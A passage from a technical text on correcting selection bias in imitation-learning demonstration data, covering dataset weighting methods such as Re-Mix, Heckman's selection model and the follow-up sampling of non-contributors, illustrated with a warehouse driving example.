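Most of this evidence comes from classification, where each image has one correct label. Demonstrators can take different actions in exactly the same state, and then no policy can fit them all. With weights of 10 and 2.5, the loss at the junction is

−600 log(1 − p) − 400 log p

where p is the clone's probability of taking the shortcut. The minimum is at p = 0.4, and longer training only brings the clone closer to it. Weights keep their full effect here, however large the network. This may help explain why copied labels worked in the annotation study by Eckman and colleagues, where annotators disagreed about identical tweets.

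Camera images are almost never identical, though. Each of the 220 recorded drivers reached the junction in slightly different light, so a large network could link each image to that driver's choice. In the extreme case, the clone would respond to a new image by copying the choice made in the most similar recorded image. If that similarity had nothing to do with driving style, the clone would take the shortcut 73% of the time, whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton tested something close to this by flipping 5% of the training labels, which made the classes overlap in principle. The network could still fit every training example, and the weights still had little effect.

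Robot policies can come close to this point. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on 970,000 robot episodes. Its performance on real robots kept improving until it predicted more than 95% of the training actions correctly. The final run made 27 passes through the data, whereas language model training usually makes one or two. Nobody appears to have measured how much effect population weights keep in a policy trained for that long.

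Engineers can check whether the weights still affect their own clone by averaging its shortcut probability over junction images held back from training. An average near 40% means the weights have corrected the bias, and one near 73% means their effect has faded. If the engineers stop training when the loss on held-back episodes is lowest, that loss needs the same weights, because those episodes went through the same selection.

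Giving an episode a very small weight is more like deleting it. In the corruption tests by Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri, one episode could count 2,000 times as much as another, and the weighted clone beat the best alternative by an average of 122% when the corruption affected actions. A population correction rarely needs such extreme weights.

### Why frequent behaviours dominate

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, whose tests with unequal numbers of demonstrations showed that clones do worse on rare behaviours, also offer a proof of why this happens. In the model of Parekh and colleagues, the state is a single number s. Behaviour i applies in its own range of states, where the demonstrator's average action is θᵢs, and it supplies a share ρᵢ of the data. The policy has to use one number θ for all the behaviours. If the states in each range have the same average squared size, the behaviour-cloning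 loss is, apart from constants, proportional to

Σ ρᵢ (θᵢ − θ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = Σ ρᵢθᵢ, an average of the behaviours weighted by how often they appear. If 90% of the data have θ₁ = 1 and 10% have θ₂ = −1, the policy learns θ = 0.8.

The proof depends on the policy being too simple to represent both behaviours. Equal weights would give θ = 0, which is fairer but matches neither. A neural network could learn 1 in one range of states and −1 in the other, because the two behaviours never conflict. For networks, Parekh and colleagues give a weaker result, that the mismatch on behaviour i is at most L/ρᵢ, where L is the total mismatch at the end of training and ρᵢ is the behaviour's share of the data. If L is 0.05, the mismatch could be as high as 0.5 on a behaviour with 10% of the data, but only 0.06 on one with 90%. The bound permits a large mismatch on a rare behaviour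 but doesn't prove there will be one, and it shrinks to zero as the network fits all the data.

Weighting helped in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. Demonstrations of each rare behaviour were copied until it had an equal share of the data. In four of five cases, the resulting clones did about as well as clones trained on a dataset balanced without copying. The exception was a block on the right of the table, where a switch often got in the robot's way. Repeating nine demonstrations there did not provide as much variety as 21 different ones.

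### Weights for whole datasets

Equal weights don't account for some behaviours being harder to learn than others. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) automatically sets a weight for each dataset or scene. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a policy for the mix of datasets on which the policy does worst.

A high loss alone is a poor guide to which datasets need more weight. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two datasets. The first is so noisy that no policy can get its loss below 0.90. On the second, the current policy has a loss of 0.60, but a reference policy has already reached 0.50. Weighting by loss puts all the weight on the first dataset, where no improvement is possible, while weighting by excess loss, the gap between the policy's loss and the reference's, puts it all on the second.

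Re-Mix has four stages:

1. Rescale each dataset's actions to the same average and spread, and sort them into bins.
2. Train a reference policy on the pooled data, stopping before it overfits any dataset.
3. Train a second policy. At each step, raise the weights of the datasets with the largest excess loss, then update the policy using the new weights.
4. Average the weights over that run and use them to train the final policy.

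The rescaling and the early stop both matter a great deal. In a test that mixed real demonstrations with random actions, the random actions got 94% of the weight under a cruder rescaling and 16% under this one. The early stop is necessary because a reference policy that has memorised its data has a loss near zero, so the excess loss nearly equals the ordinary loss. Using a reference policy from 50,000 steps later lowered success by more than 15% on average.

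Hejna and colleagues tested Re-Mix on 11 datasets containing 350,000 demonstrations altogether. Its weights outperformed sampling each dataset in proportion to its size by 38% on average, and experts' hand-picked weights by 32%, over four tasks with ten trials each. Re-Mix raised the share of one small dataset, Toto, from 3.4% to 16.3%. Toto contains pouring movements, which may have helped with one of the test tasks, flipping a bowl. But Re-Mix probably raised Toto's share because its actions follow an unusual distribution, which they acknowledge is not necessarily a good reason.

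The weights made no notable difference on Bridge, a collection of 50,000 demonstrations from one type of robot. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the policy could already fit every scene, as we would expect from the work on classifiers. The weights mattered more when they were used to decide which data to delete. With only a quarter of the data in the 11 datasets left, policies succeeded 82.5% of the time with Re-Mix's selection, 52.5% with the experts' selection and 37.5% with proportional sampling.

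Sima and colleagues reduced the computation needed by running the search with a small policy of 15 million parameters. They used 9,500 episodes in seven groups and tested the resulting weights on a policy with 50 million parameters. Its average success rate was 68.4% with equal weights for each group, 74.8% with Re-Mix's weights and 76.2% with theirs. The difference between the last two is too small to show which weights are better. The success rate on the worst group rose from 51.4% with equal weights to 68.5% with theirs, but reached only 54.2% when they removed the reference policy from the search. The weights still had an effect after the final policy had trained for a million steps, possibly in part because the training included weight decay, which is related to L2 regularisation.

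### Learning the target for each behaviour

How well excess loss works depends on the reference policy. Parekh and colleagues gave Re-Mix 60 good demonstrations and 30 poor ones of picking up a block. The reference policy had a lower loss on the poor demonstrations, which made them appear to leave more room for improvement, so Re-Mix raised their share of the weight from 33% to 53%. In a similar test, Re-Mix's weights lowered success on all five behaviours, four of them significantly.

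Their alternative replaces the reference policy's loss with an estimate of the lowest loss that the policy could reach on each behaviour. For behaviour i, it works as follows:

1. Give every group of demonstrations a weight αⱼ, and update the policy's parameters θ by one or a few steps on the weighted loss: θ′ = θ − β₁∇ Σⱼ αⱼLⱼ(θ).
2. Measure the new policy's loss on behaviour i alone, Lᵢ(θ′), and calculate how it would have changed if the weights in the first step had been slightly different.
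3. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers Lᵢ(θ′), and repeat until they settle. The loss at that point is the target for behaviour i.

The second step is called a meta-gradient because it differentiates through a training step. With a single update, the third step changes αⱼ in proportion to ∇Lᵢ(θ′) · ∇Lⱼ(θ). Group j gains weight if training on it also improves behaviour i, so demonstrations of picking up a block on the left can help with a block in the middle. After finding a target for every behaviour, the method runs the same kind of robust optimisation as Re-Mix, raising the weights of the behaviours furthest from their targets. It then trains the final policy.

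With the 60 good and 30 poor demonstrations, this method put 94% of the weight on the good ones. Its policy picked up blocks significantly more often than Re-Mix's in two of three positions. The methods did not differ significantly on the task of opening a drawer or moving a slider (p = 0.18). With unequal numbers of good demonstrations and no poor ones, the method significantly outperformed unweighted training on every behaviour.

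The researchers ran all of these experiments in simulation and gave the method each demonstration's group label. Hand-chosen weights still did better in some cases. Parekh and colleagues point out that equal imitation error does not mean equal success. A robot can drop a ball into a large bin with imprecise movements, but a small error makes it miss a moving target.

### How OpenVLA handled DROID

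Teams also set dataset weights by judgement. OpenVLA's developers included DROID, a large and varied collection of robot demonstrations, at a cautious 10% of the training mix. The policy's accuracy on DROID's actions stayed low, so they removed DROID for the final third of training and shared its weight among the other datasets. DROID therefore averaged about 6.7% of the mix over the whole run.

Parekh and colleagues describe the removal of DROID as downsampling to improve performance. *OpenVLA* more cautiously describes it as a precaution, and says the low accuracy suggested that DROID might need a larger weight or a larger model. Low accuracy can mean that the data are poor or that the demonstrators and scenes are varied. In the second case, removing the dataset discards the variety that made it worth collecting.

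Later projects have made different choices. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026) filtered DROID to 35,238 successful demonstrations with usable depth and camera data and instructions that described a task, then trained a policy on them. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) removed failed episodes and idle stretches from DROID, then gave the remaining data 20% of its training mix.

There is still no standard rule for the weights. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) samples all its data equally, so large datasets dominate, while *Rho* (2026) uses fixed weights meant to balance the size of each source against coverage of different robots. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* makes each source's share proportional to the square root of its number of frames. If one source has 1 million frames and another has 100 million, the smaller one gets 9% of the mix instead of 1%. Each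 frame's weight is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of its source's size, the same compromise that Zhao and Thrampoulidis use for rare classes.

The choice matters because adding data can make a policy worse. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), pooling public datasets with recordings from additional robots lowered the success rate to 73.8%, and adding simulated data lowered it to 72.1%.

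### Performance weights and population weights

Unlike post-stratification, none of these methods is designed to match a stated population. Their weights depend on the network, the difficulty of the task and the length of training. The table shows what each approach would do at the warehouse junction if training worked perfectly and every driver reached the same recorded state.

| Weights based on | Clone's shortcut rate |
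|---|---|
| No weights | 73% |
| Staff roster | 40% |
| Worst loss on either group | 50% |
| Re-Mix's excess loss | 73% |
| Meta-gradient targets | 50% |

Re-Mix would not correct the selection bias. Its reference policy, trained on the pooled recordings, takes the shortcut 73% of the time. A policy that took the shortcut less often would have a higher loss than the reference on shortcut episodes, so the worst excess loss is smallest at 73%. The meta-gradient method would set the target loss for both groups to zero, because a policy trained on one group alone could predict that group perfectly. Making the two losses equal then gives a policy that takes the shortcut 50% of the time, whatever the roster contains.

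The approaches give the same result if the target gives every group an equal share and the groups are equally hard to learn. In the block-picking test, all three positions were equally likely, so post-stratification would give the 9 demonstrations of the rare position a weight of 2.3 and the other 54 a weight of 0.78. Parekh and colleagues produced the same balance by copying. The choice of approach also makes no difference if no two groups act in the same states and the network learns all of them perfectly.

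Engineers can multiply the two kinds of weight together if the recorded state shows which task the demonstrator is doing. Suppose a performance method gives a difficult delivery a weight of 3. Careful drivers' episodes of that delivery would then get a weight of 3 × 10 = 30, and shortcut-takers' episodes 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The difficult delivery would count for more in training, but each careful driver's episode would still have four times the weight of a shortcut-taker's.

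## Heckman's correction for selection on unobserved traits

The weights in the earlier sections needed either a trusted random sample or a variable, such as a driver's shift, that accounts for who took part. Analysts often have neither. Suppose confident warehouse drivers go faster and also mind cameras less, but no roster records confidence. Weighting by shift or age would then leave slower drivers under-represented.

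Inverse probability weights can even increase the error. Suppose the drivers' preferred speeds average 30 km/h. The company picks 2,000 drivers at random and asks them to carry a camera, 1,000 by email and 1,000 in person, with the type of request also assigned at random. Of those emailed, 10% agree, and their preferred speeds average 35.3 km/h. Of those asked in person, 50% agree, and theirs average 32.4. The average for all 600 recorded drivers is 32.9. Weighting counts each emailed driver 10 times and each of the others twice, which moves the average further from the truth, to 33.8. This happens because the emailed volunteers get larger weights for having been less likely to agree, and their speeds are also further from the true average.

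James Heckman's selection model uses the gap between the two groups to estimate how much faster volunteers are than everyone else.

### Two equations and the inverse Mills ratio

One equation describes who enters the data, and the other describes what people do:

recorded if w′g + u > 0

y = x′b + ε

Here y is a numerical behaviour such as speed, x holds the known facts that affect it, and w holds the known facts that affect recording. The coefficients b and g measure how much each fact matters. Everything else that affects willingness to be recorded goes into u, and everything else that affects behaviour goes into ε. Heckman assumes that u and ε are jointly normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations 1 and σ, respectively. If ρ is zero, selection is ignorable given the known facts. An unrecorded trait like confidence raises both u and ε, which makes ρ positive.

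Under joint normality, ε equals ρσu plus a remainder that is unrelated to u. A person with selection index c = w′g enters the data if u is greater than −c. Among recorded people, the average of ε is therefore ρσ times the average of u above that cutoff. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative probability, that average is

E[u | u > −c] = (1/Φ(c)) ∫ u φ(u) du = φ(c)/Φ(c)

where the integral runs from −c to infinity. It equals φ(c) because uφ(u) is the derivative of −φ(u). The ratio φ(c)/Φ(c) is called the inverse Mills ratio, λ(c), and the average behaviour in the data is

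E[y | x, recorded] = x′b + ρσλ(w′g)

The last term is the selection bias. In the warehouse, σ is 5 km/h and ρ is 0.6, so ρσ is 3. The inverse Mills ratio is 1.755 when 10% of people take part, 0.798 when 50% do and 0.195 when 90% do. Multiplying by 3 gives biases of 5.3, 2.4 and 0.6 km/h.

Heckman's procedure estimates the model in two steps:

1. Fit a probit regression, which models the recording probability as Φ(w′g), to everyone, whether or not they are in the data.
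2. Calculate λ for each recorded person, then regress y on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. To predict behaviour in the whole population, use x′b and leave out the λ term.

The first step of Heckman's correction needs information about people who are not in the sample. Du, Wu and Tong (2021), in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, give the example of predicting college achievement, where the test scores of applicants who never enrolled are still available. A folder of uploaded game clips has no such information about players who uploaded nothing.

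### Why something must change participation alone

The warehouse has two unknowns, the average speed m and the product ρσ, and the two requests supply two equations:

35.3 = m + 1.755ρσ

32.4 = m + 0.798ρσ

Subtracting one from the other gives ρσ ≈ 3, and then m ≈ 30.

This works because the company chose at random how to ask each driver. The drivers who got an email and those who got a personal request have the same average speed overall, so the gap between the recorded averages must come from who agreed. The form of the request affects whether a driver is in the data but does not otherwise affect how fast that driver goes. Economists call this condition the exclusion restriction, and they call a variable like this an instrument.

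Suppose instead that everyone got the same request, and that 10% of day drivers and 50% of night drivers agreed. The recorded averages of 35.3 and 32.4 could then mean that faster people volunteer or, equally well, that volunteers are typical and day drivers really are faster.

Software will still produce an estimate without an instrument. If x and w contain the same variables, the model can separate selection from behaviour only because λ follows a curve while x′b is a straight line. But the curve is very slight. As participation rises from 30% to 70%, the bias in the warehouse falls from 3.5 to 1.5 km/h and stays within about 0.1 km/h of a straight line. The regression then has two nearly identical variables (collinearity) and can't reliably separate their effects.

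Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, describe studies of criminal sentencing in which the correction term was correlated at 0.9 or more with the severity of the crime. They reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used Heckman's method and found only four with a potentially valid exclusion restriction. Only three of the 25 clearly used the inverse Mills ratio, and many researchers appear to have used a predicted probability instead. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, concludes that when collinearity is a problem, ordinary regression on the selected data is the most robust of the simple methods. Ordinary regression leaves the selection bias in place, but the corrected estimate could be further from the truth.

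An instrument that barely changes participation helps little. With 1,000 drivers in each group and participation rates of 10% and 50%, the estimate of the average speed has a standard error of about 0.5 km/h. If the personal request raised participation only to 12%, the standard error would be about 11 km/h, even if the analyst knew both participation rates exactly. This is because the recorded averages would differ by only 0.3 km/h, and the correction would multiply any chance error in that difference by about 19.

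### Relaxing the normal distribution

Even with a strong instrument, the estimate depends partly on assuming a normal distribution. Suppose that anyone who would agree to an email would also agree in person. The most willing 10% of drivers average 35.3 km/h. The 50% who agree in person average 32.4, so the 40% who agree only when asked in person must average 31.7. The other half never agree, and nobody has measured their speed. The normal distribution implies that they average 27.6, which makes the average for all drivers 30. If they actually average 25, the overall average is 28.7.

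Assuming the wrong error distribution can also create the appearance of selection. The simulations in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem* show that, when collinearity is severe, fitting both equations together by maximum likelihood can produce false evidence of severe selection bias if the errors are not normal.

Semiparametric methods don't assume a normal distribution. The term ρσλ is a control function, an extra variable that corrects for selection bias in a regression. A semiparametric version replaces it with a flexible function of the participation probability, estimated from the data. This can show how an observed factor changes behaviour, such as how much drivers slow down with a heavy load. It can't find the average speed unless nearly everyone in some group takes part, a condition known as identification at infinity. For yes-or-no behaviour, such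 as taking a shortcut, estimating the average level requires an assumption about the distribution's shape.

Copulas offer a compromise by joining two separate distributions into a joint one while allowing the link between them to take different shapes, such as a stronger link among the least willing people. McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, applied copulas to HIV testing in rural South Africa, where only 45% of women agreed to a test. Their instruments were a food voucher that interviewers gave to some households and the identity of the interviewer, since some interviewers persuade more people than others.

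Among the women who took the test, 27% had HIV. Predicting the missing results from background facts gave 28%, Heckman's normal model gave 35%, and the best-fitting copula gave 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 41%. The true rate is unknown, but under both selection models, women with HIV were less likely to take the test. For men, the copula estimate based on the voucher alone was 33%, with an interval of 19% to 46%, which is too wide to be of much use.

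A shadow variable, such as the parents' report in the earlier example of teachers' assessments, can replace the instrument. Unlike an instrument, it is related to behaviour and not directly to recording. Suppose the company measures the tyre wear on every driver's cart, and drivers don't consider their tyres when deciding about the camera. Among recorded drivers, the average wear at each speed is 1 mm plus 0.1 mm for every km/h. If the average wear over all carts is 4.00 mm, the average speed of all drivers is 30 km/h, compared with 32.4 km/h for recorded drivers. This calculation doesn't require a normal distribution, but it does require the same straight-line relationship between speed and wear among unrecorded drivers.

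### A test against complete records

In most applications nobody knows the right answer to check a correction against. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, could check their corrections because Norwegian government records covered everyone they invited to a survey about the 2020 lockdown. They randomly offered people no payment, a low payment or a high one. Participation was 45.7% without payment and 51.6% with the high payment.

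The higher payment made the sample less representative. Before the lockdown, participants offered no payment had earned 18% more than the population average, and those offered the high payment had earned 30% more. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling often made the estimates less accurate. In the high-payment group, it increased the overestimate of job losses from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

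The researchers could also use the payments to describe the people who took part only for the high payment, by the same subtraction that gave 31.7 km/h for the reluctant drivers. An estimated 32% of these people had lost their jobs or been furloughed, compared with 3% of those who would answer without payment. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, gender, immigration status or schooling, so an analyst who knew only those facts would have seen no sign of the problem. But the estimates were imprecise because the payment raised participation by only 6 percentage points. The estimated share of the reluctant group who had jobs before the lockdown was 102%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points.

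Existing methods for selection on unobserved traits, including selection models, gave either very wide ranges or estimates far from the records. Dutz and colleagues attribute this to some non-participants having seen the invitation and found the payment too low, while others never saw it. Payments and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Heckman's model has a single measure of willingness, u, so it can't represent both kinds of non-participant. A model that separated seeing the invitation from accepting it came closer to the truth.

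The same could easily happen with demonstrators. Some drivers might refuse a camera because they dislike being watched, and others might never read the email because they are too busy delivering. The first group might drive slowly and the second fast.

### Versions for machine learning

Heckman designed the two-step method for linear regression, and machine-learning researchers first adapted it to similar settings. Du and colleagues added the inverse Mills ratio to regression models that must meet a fairness condition, such as equal average predictions for two groups.

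Classification needs a different correction, because in a non-linear model the average effect of selection is no longer the inverse Mills ratio times a constant. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts from a method by the econometrician William Greene, which models the label and the selection jointly. For each person, the method draws many random values of the hidden error ε, calculates how likely the observed label and selection would be for each value, and averages the results. The paper's version, BiasCorr, also gives each unlabelled case a predicted label and an estimated chance of selection, so that those cases contribute to training the classifier.

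Because instruments are hard to find, Mai and Wu automated the choice in Heckman-FA. The method starts with all the variables that might affect selection and learns which to leave out of the prediction equation. One of their datasets has 26 variables, which gives about 67 million possible sets, so the method learns a probability of including each variable instead of trying every set. It then samples 1,000 sets and keeps the one with the best fit, provided the estimated ρ falls within a range the user chose.

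Heckman-FA lowered the squared error on test data by about 7% for crime rates in American communities and by 2.5% for defendants' risk scores, compared with ordinary regression on the selected data. But a good fit to the selected data does not show that an omitted variable has no effect on the outcome. The user also supplies outside knowledge by choosing a range for ρ, much as the informed model of chatbot feedback relied on assumed rating rates.

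*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) combines the model with deep networks. In a simulation with a strong hidden link between selection and outcome (ρ = 0.9), Howe trained groups of five networks and tested them on the kinds of cases that selection had mostly removed. The table gives the average prediction error (the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5) and how often the networks' 90% prediction intervals contained the outcome.

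| Method | Instrument available | Average error | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 0.441 | 64.4% |
| Weights from the true selection probabilities | Yes | 0.678 | 43.1% |
| Heckman, two steps | Yes | 0.002 | 88.9% |
| Heckman, two steps | No | 0.778 | 40.3% |
| Heckman, both equations at once | No | 0.582 | 84.7% |

The weights used the true probability of selection given every observed variable and still did worse than no correction, for the same reason as in the email example. In the last row, without an instrument, the five networks disagreed so much that their intervals contained most outcomes even though the predictions were badly wrong, so intervals that contain most outcomes don't show that a correction worked. The simulation favoured Heckman's method because the simulated errors were normal, as the method assumes.

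Fitting both equations at once also caused a problem specific to flexible networks. The network could match the selected data by itself, leaving the selection term nothing to explain, so the estimate of ρ fell towards zero. Howe fixed this by holding ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data, then letting it vary. By then the network had learned the selected averages, and the instrument could be used to estimate how those averages changed with participation. The two-step method did not need this fix because it estimates the selection equation before training the network.

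Howe also applied the model to public tables of AI benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report and there is no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of 1 or −1, a common sign that the data can't determine it.

### The fit with agents

Nobody appears to have applied Heckman's model to a policy trained by imitation, so the case for doing so rests on surveys and ordinary prediction tasks. Imitation differs from these most in what the analyst knows about the missing cases. In a survey, x might be a person's age, which a register lists for everyone, but in behaviour cloning x is the state, and an unrecorded episode's states are missing along with its actions. The company knows that 900 drivers ignored its email but not how many of them entered the narrow aisle, so it can't fit the first equation separately for that state.

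An instrument must also not affect which states the drivers visit. Suppose the company randomly offers some drivers a larger payment to carry a camera, and those who accept it choose busier routes to look productive. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of an episode, but the drivers who later reach a busy aisle with the larger payment may be less confident than those who reach it without. Comparing their speeds there would mix this difference with the effect of selection, even if the payment has no direct effect on speed.

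Many actions are discrete choices, and Bushway and colleagues note that Heckman's two-step method has no simple equivalent for these. Suppose that 80% of the drivers who agree by email take a shortcut, as do 30% of those who agree in person. With participation again at 10% and 50%, the linear formula gives a population rate of −12%. A bivariate probit, the version of Heckman's correction that McGovern and colleagues used for HIV status, keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but it would still have to cover every choice in every state.

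Robot actions are often continuous but have many parts. Applying the correction to an arm with seven joints would require seven correlations with willingness, plus those between the joints. *Consistency of Heckman-type two-step Estimators for the Multivariate Sample-Selection Model* (Tauchmann, 2009) addresses models with several outcomes, but its theory for a few linear equations does not cover a network that maps camera images to movements.

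Correcting an average can also produce an action that nobody would take. In the earlier example, drivers pass 30 cm to the left or right of a post, and selection shifts their recorded average from 0 to 24 cm left of centre. The average shifts because selection changes how many drivers are recorded on each route, not where they drive. If a policy samples one of the two routes and the engineer then subtracts the 24 cm bias, a left-hand pass moves to 6 cm from the centre and the cart hits the post.

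Applying the correction at every step causes a similar error. Suppose a policy predicts the next speed from the current one, and recorded drivers average 2.4 km/h too fast. Subtracting 2.4 km/h at each step would stop a cart travelling at 32.4 km/h within 14 steps. The current speed already reflects most of the driver's confidence, so the next action may contain little additional bias. Steps in one episode also share the same hidden trait, so 500 steps from one driver provide far less evidence about selection than one step from each of 500 drivers.

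Finally, people may decide what to keep after seeing how the episode went. If game players upload triumphs and disasters equally often, the correlation between their willingness to upload and their performance can be zero. An analyst using Heckman's model would then find no selection, although the clips contain far too little ordinary play.

The model may be more useful for choosing weights than for correcting a policy's outputs. An engineer could fit it to one number per driver, such as average speed, and then calculate the recording probability of a driver with speed y:

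P(recorded | y) = Φ((c + ρ(y − m)/σ) / √(1 − ρ²))

For drivers who got the personal request, c is zero. The probability is 77% at 35 km/h and 23% at 25 km/h, so their episodes would get weights of 1.3 and 4.4. These weights depend on the behaviour, unlike the ones that raised the average to 33.8. They also leave every recorded action unchanged, so no cart would hit the post.

This approach corrects only for selection related to average speed. The weights also rely on the normal distribution where data are scarcest. For example, an emailed driver who prefers 20 km/h has a recording probability of about 0.1%, and so a weight of about 1,000. As with any weights, their effect may fade in a large network that memorises its training data.

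### Possible instruments for demonstrations

The most credible choice is for the company to invite every driver but randomly vary how persuasive the invitation is. Inviting only some drivers doesn't help, because those without an invitation supply no recordings. The invitations also must not change how people drive. A personal visit that mentions safety, for example, might persuade more drivers to take part but also make them slow down.

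Payments are more likely to distort demonstrations than surveys of existing facts. A food voucher can't change whether someone already has HIV, but a payment for demonstrations comes before the behaviour the company wants to record and could change it. Paying for each completed delivery would encourage people to hurry. A randomly assigned flat payment for agreeing to carry the camera is safer, though people might still take more care because they feel indebted to the company.

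If a company changes its payments without randomising them, the change may coincide with something else. The South African interviewers gave out vouchers only in the last ten weeks of the survey, so McGovern and colleagues had to adjust for the month. A warehouse that raised its camera payment in November would be entering its busiest season, when people may drive faster anyway.

An instrument for Heckman's correction has to change how willing a person must be to end up in the data. A purely random logging outage doesn't do this, so using one as an instrument gives the wrong answer. Suppose 50% of drivers agree to be recorded, and a server failure then destroys four fifths of the recordings at random. Only 10% of drivers remain in the data, but their average speed is still 32.4 km/h because the failure had nothing to do with willingness. Heckman's formula would wrongly estimate no selection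 bias, because the average is the same at 50% and 10%. An outage could work as an instrument if it disabled automatic recording, so that only people willing to start the camera by hand remained.

The recruiter can also serve as an instrument, as the interviewers did in South Africa. Recruiters would have to be matched to drivers by chance, and any who also train the drivers would affect their behaviour. Howe suggests using the sensor, site, annotator or batch that produced each record, but most of these are doubtful instruments for demonstrations. Sites differ in their objects and layouts, and the nearest equivalent of an annotator is the demonstrator, whose identity clearly affects behaviour.

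Analysts can partly check whether a candidate variable is close to random. *Frequency of HIV-testing and factors associated with multiple lifetime HIV-testing*, a study of men in rural Zambia, considered the time of day and the day of the week of the interviewer's visit, among other variables. Participants' characteristics were related to the day of the week but not to the time of day, so the researchers used the time of day. A robotics team could similarly check whether the operators it approached in the morning have as much experience as those it approached in the afternoon. The check can't cover unrecorded traits, which are the reason for using Heckman's model.

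Teams that did not randomize any part of recruitment may still know how many requests each person needed before agreeing. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses data only from people who responded, and extends the trend from early to late responders to those who never responded. If drivers who agreed at once average 35 km/h and those who agreed after three reminders average 32, those who never agreed may be slower still. The Norwegian survey suggests caution, because the people who responded after reminders differed from those who needed more money.

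## Collecting data so that selection can be measured

Every correction so far depends on some assumption about the unrecorded episodes. A company that has not yet started recording can do better by recording at least a few of the episodes it would otherwise miss and counting all of them.

### Recording a random share of episodes

In the earlier example of game clips, half of all plays were risky, but 91% of the uploaded clips showed risky plays. Suppose the software also saves each play with a 1% chance, regardless of what happens in it. Out of 10,000 plays, it saves about 100, and about half of those are risky. The standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, small enough to show that 91% overestimates how often players take risks.

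The hundred randomly sampled plays are too few to train on, but they can serve as the trusted sample for weighting the 1,100 clips that players uploaded. The odds of a risky play are 10 to 1 in the clips and about 1 to 1 in the random sample, so each safe clip should count ten times as much as a risky one. The 95% interval for that factor is about 6 to 16, and sampling a larger share of plays at random would narrow it.

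The software has to make the random draw before the episode starts, because selection bias returns if someone can watch the episode before deciding whether to save it. Keeping a random share mostly takes storage and time to label dull episodes. Failures in the random share can still be useful for training if someone labels them, as in the cube-lifting tests by Miyamoto and colleagues.

The draw can only cover people who have agreed to it, so it measures which of their episodes they keep but gives no information about people who refused. Agreeing to upload highlights is also different from agreeing to random recording, which may capture a password or a private message. A company can let people delete such episodes afterwards, but every deletion brings back a little selection, so the company should at least count the deletions.

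### Counting what is missing

Counts are easy to collect and contain none of the recorded behaviour. A company can note how many people it asked, how many refused, how many episodes began, and how many episodes were paused, deleted or filtered out. The counts are more useful when split by categories such as shift or software application. With Meta's pause option, for example, the number and length of pauses in each application would have shown where the recordings were sparse.

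For imitation, the most useful count is often the number of visits to a state, such as a door counter's total for the narrow aisle.

Totals can also narrow the range of possible answers when the reason for selection is unknown. In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) calculate such ranges and tighten them with survey response rates and population averages. They used the method to estimate the effect of education on income in UK Biobank, a health study whose volunteers are far from typical. A few population facts were enough to give an informative range.

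Counts can still identify people when groups are small. If only one member of the payroll team works nights, a count of nine pauses by "night payroll staff" on Tuesday shows what that person did. Merging small groups and leaving out exact times reduces this risk but leaves less detail for the correction. A promise to erase an episode completely may also rule out keeping a record of who asked for the deletion. A running total of deletions without names is enough for most purposes.

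### Following up people who did not contribute

Counts show how many people stayed out, but not how they behave. Postal surveys are cheap but have the same problem, because many people do not reply. *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a 1946 paper by the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, proposes sending the questionnaire to everyone and then interviewing a random sample of those who do not reply.

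In the warehouse, 780 of the 1,000 drivers did not contribute. Suppose the company picks a random quarter of them, 195 people, and persuades them all to carry a camera for one trip. On average this adds 135 careful drivers and 60 who take the shortcut. Each of the 195 stands for four non-contributors, so the estimated shortcut rate is (160 + 4 × 60)/1,000, or 40%. To make this estimate, the company doesn't need to know why people refused. Its 415 recordings have an effective sample size of about 299, because the follow-up recordings carry more weight.

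Hansen and Hurwitz also worked out how many people to follow up for a given budget. If behaviour varies as much among non-contributors as in the whole population, the fraction that gives the most precise average is

f = √(c₁/c₂)

where c₁ is the average cost of a voluntary recording, including the requests that nobody answered, and c₂ is the cost of a follow-up recording. At $10 and $160, the company should follow up one non-contributor in four. Training a policy may justify a larger fraction, since the formula is designed for estimating an average.

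Large surveys still use this method. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes a US survey that had 2,171 possible respondents outstanding after about ten weeks. The organisers kept a random half and pursued them for about ten more weeks. The people they reached late were more likely than earlier respondents to have a degree, work full time and live in a large city, but did not differ significantly by gender or race. About 410 of the 2,812 final interviews counted double, which reduces the effective sample size to roughly 2,570. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the 2024 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2025) describes a similar follow-up in a survey of about 3.5 million addresses a year. The bureau also uses administrative records to compare households that answered with those that did not, as a company could with its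 staff records.

The second request has to be more persuasive than the first. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* warns that following up a sample in the same way as before may achieve little besides saving money. For demonstrations, the second request might involve a personal visit, a larger payment or a camera that blurs faces.

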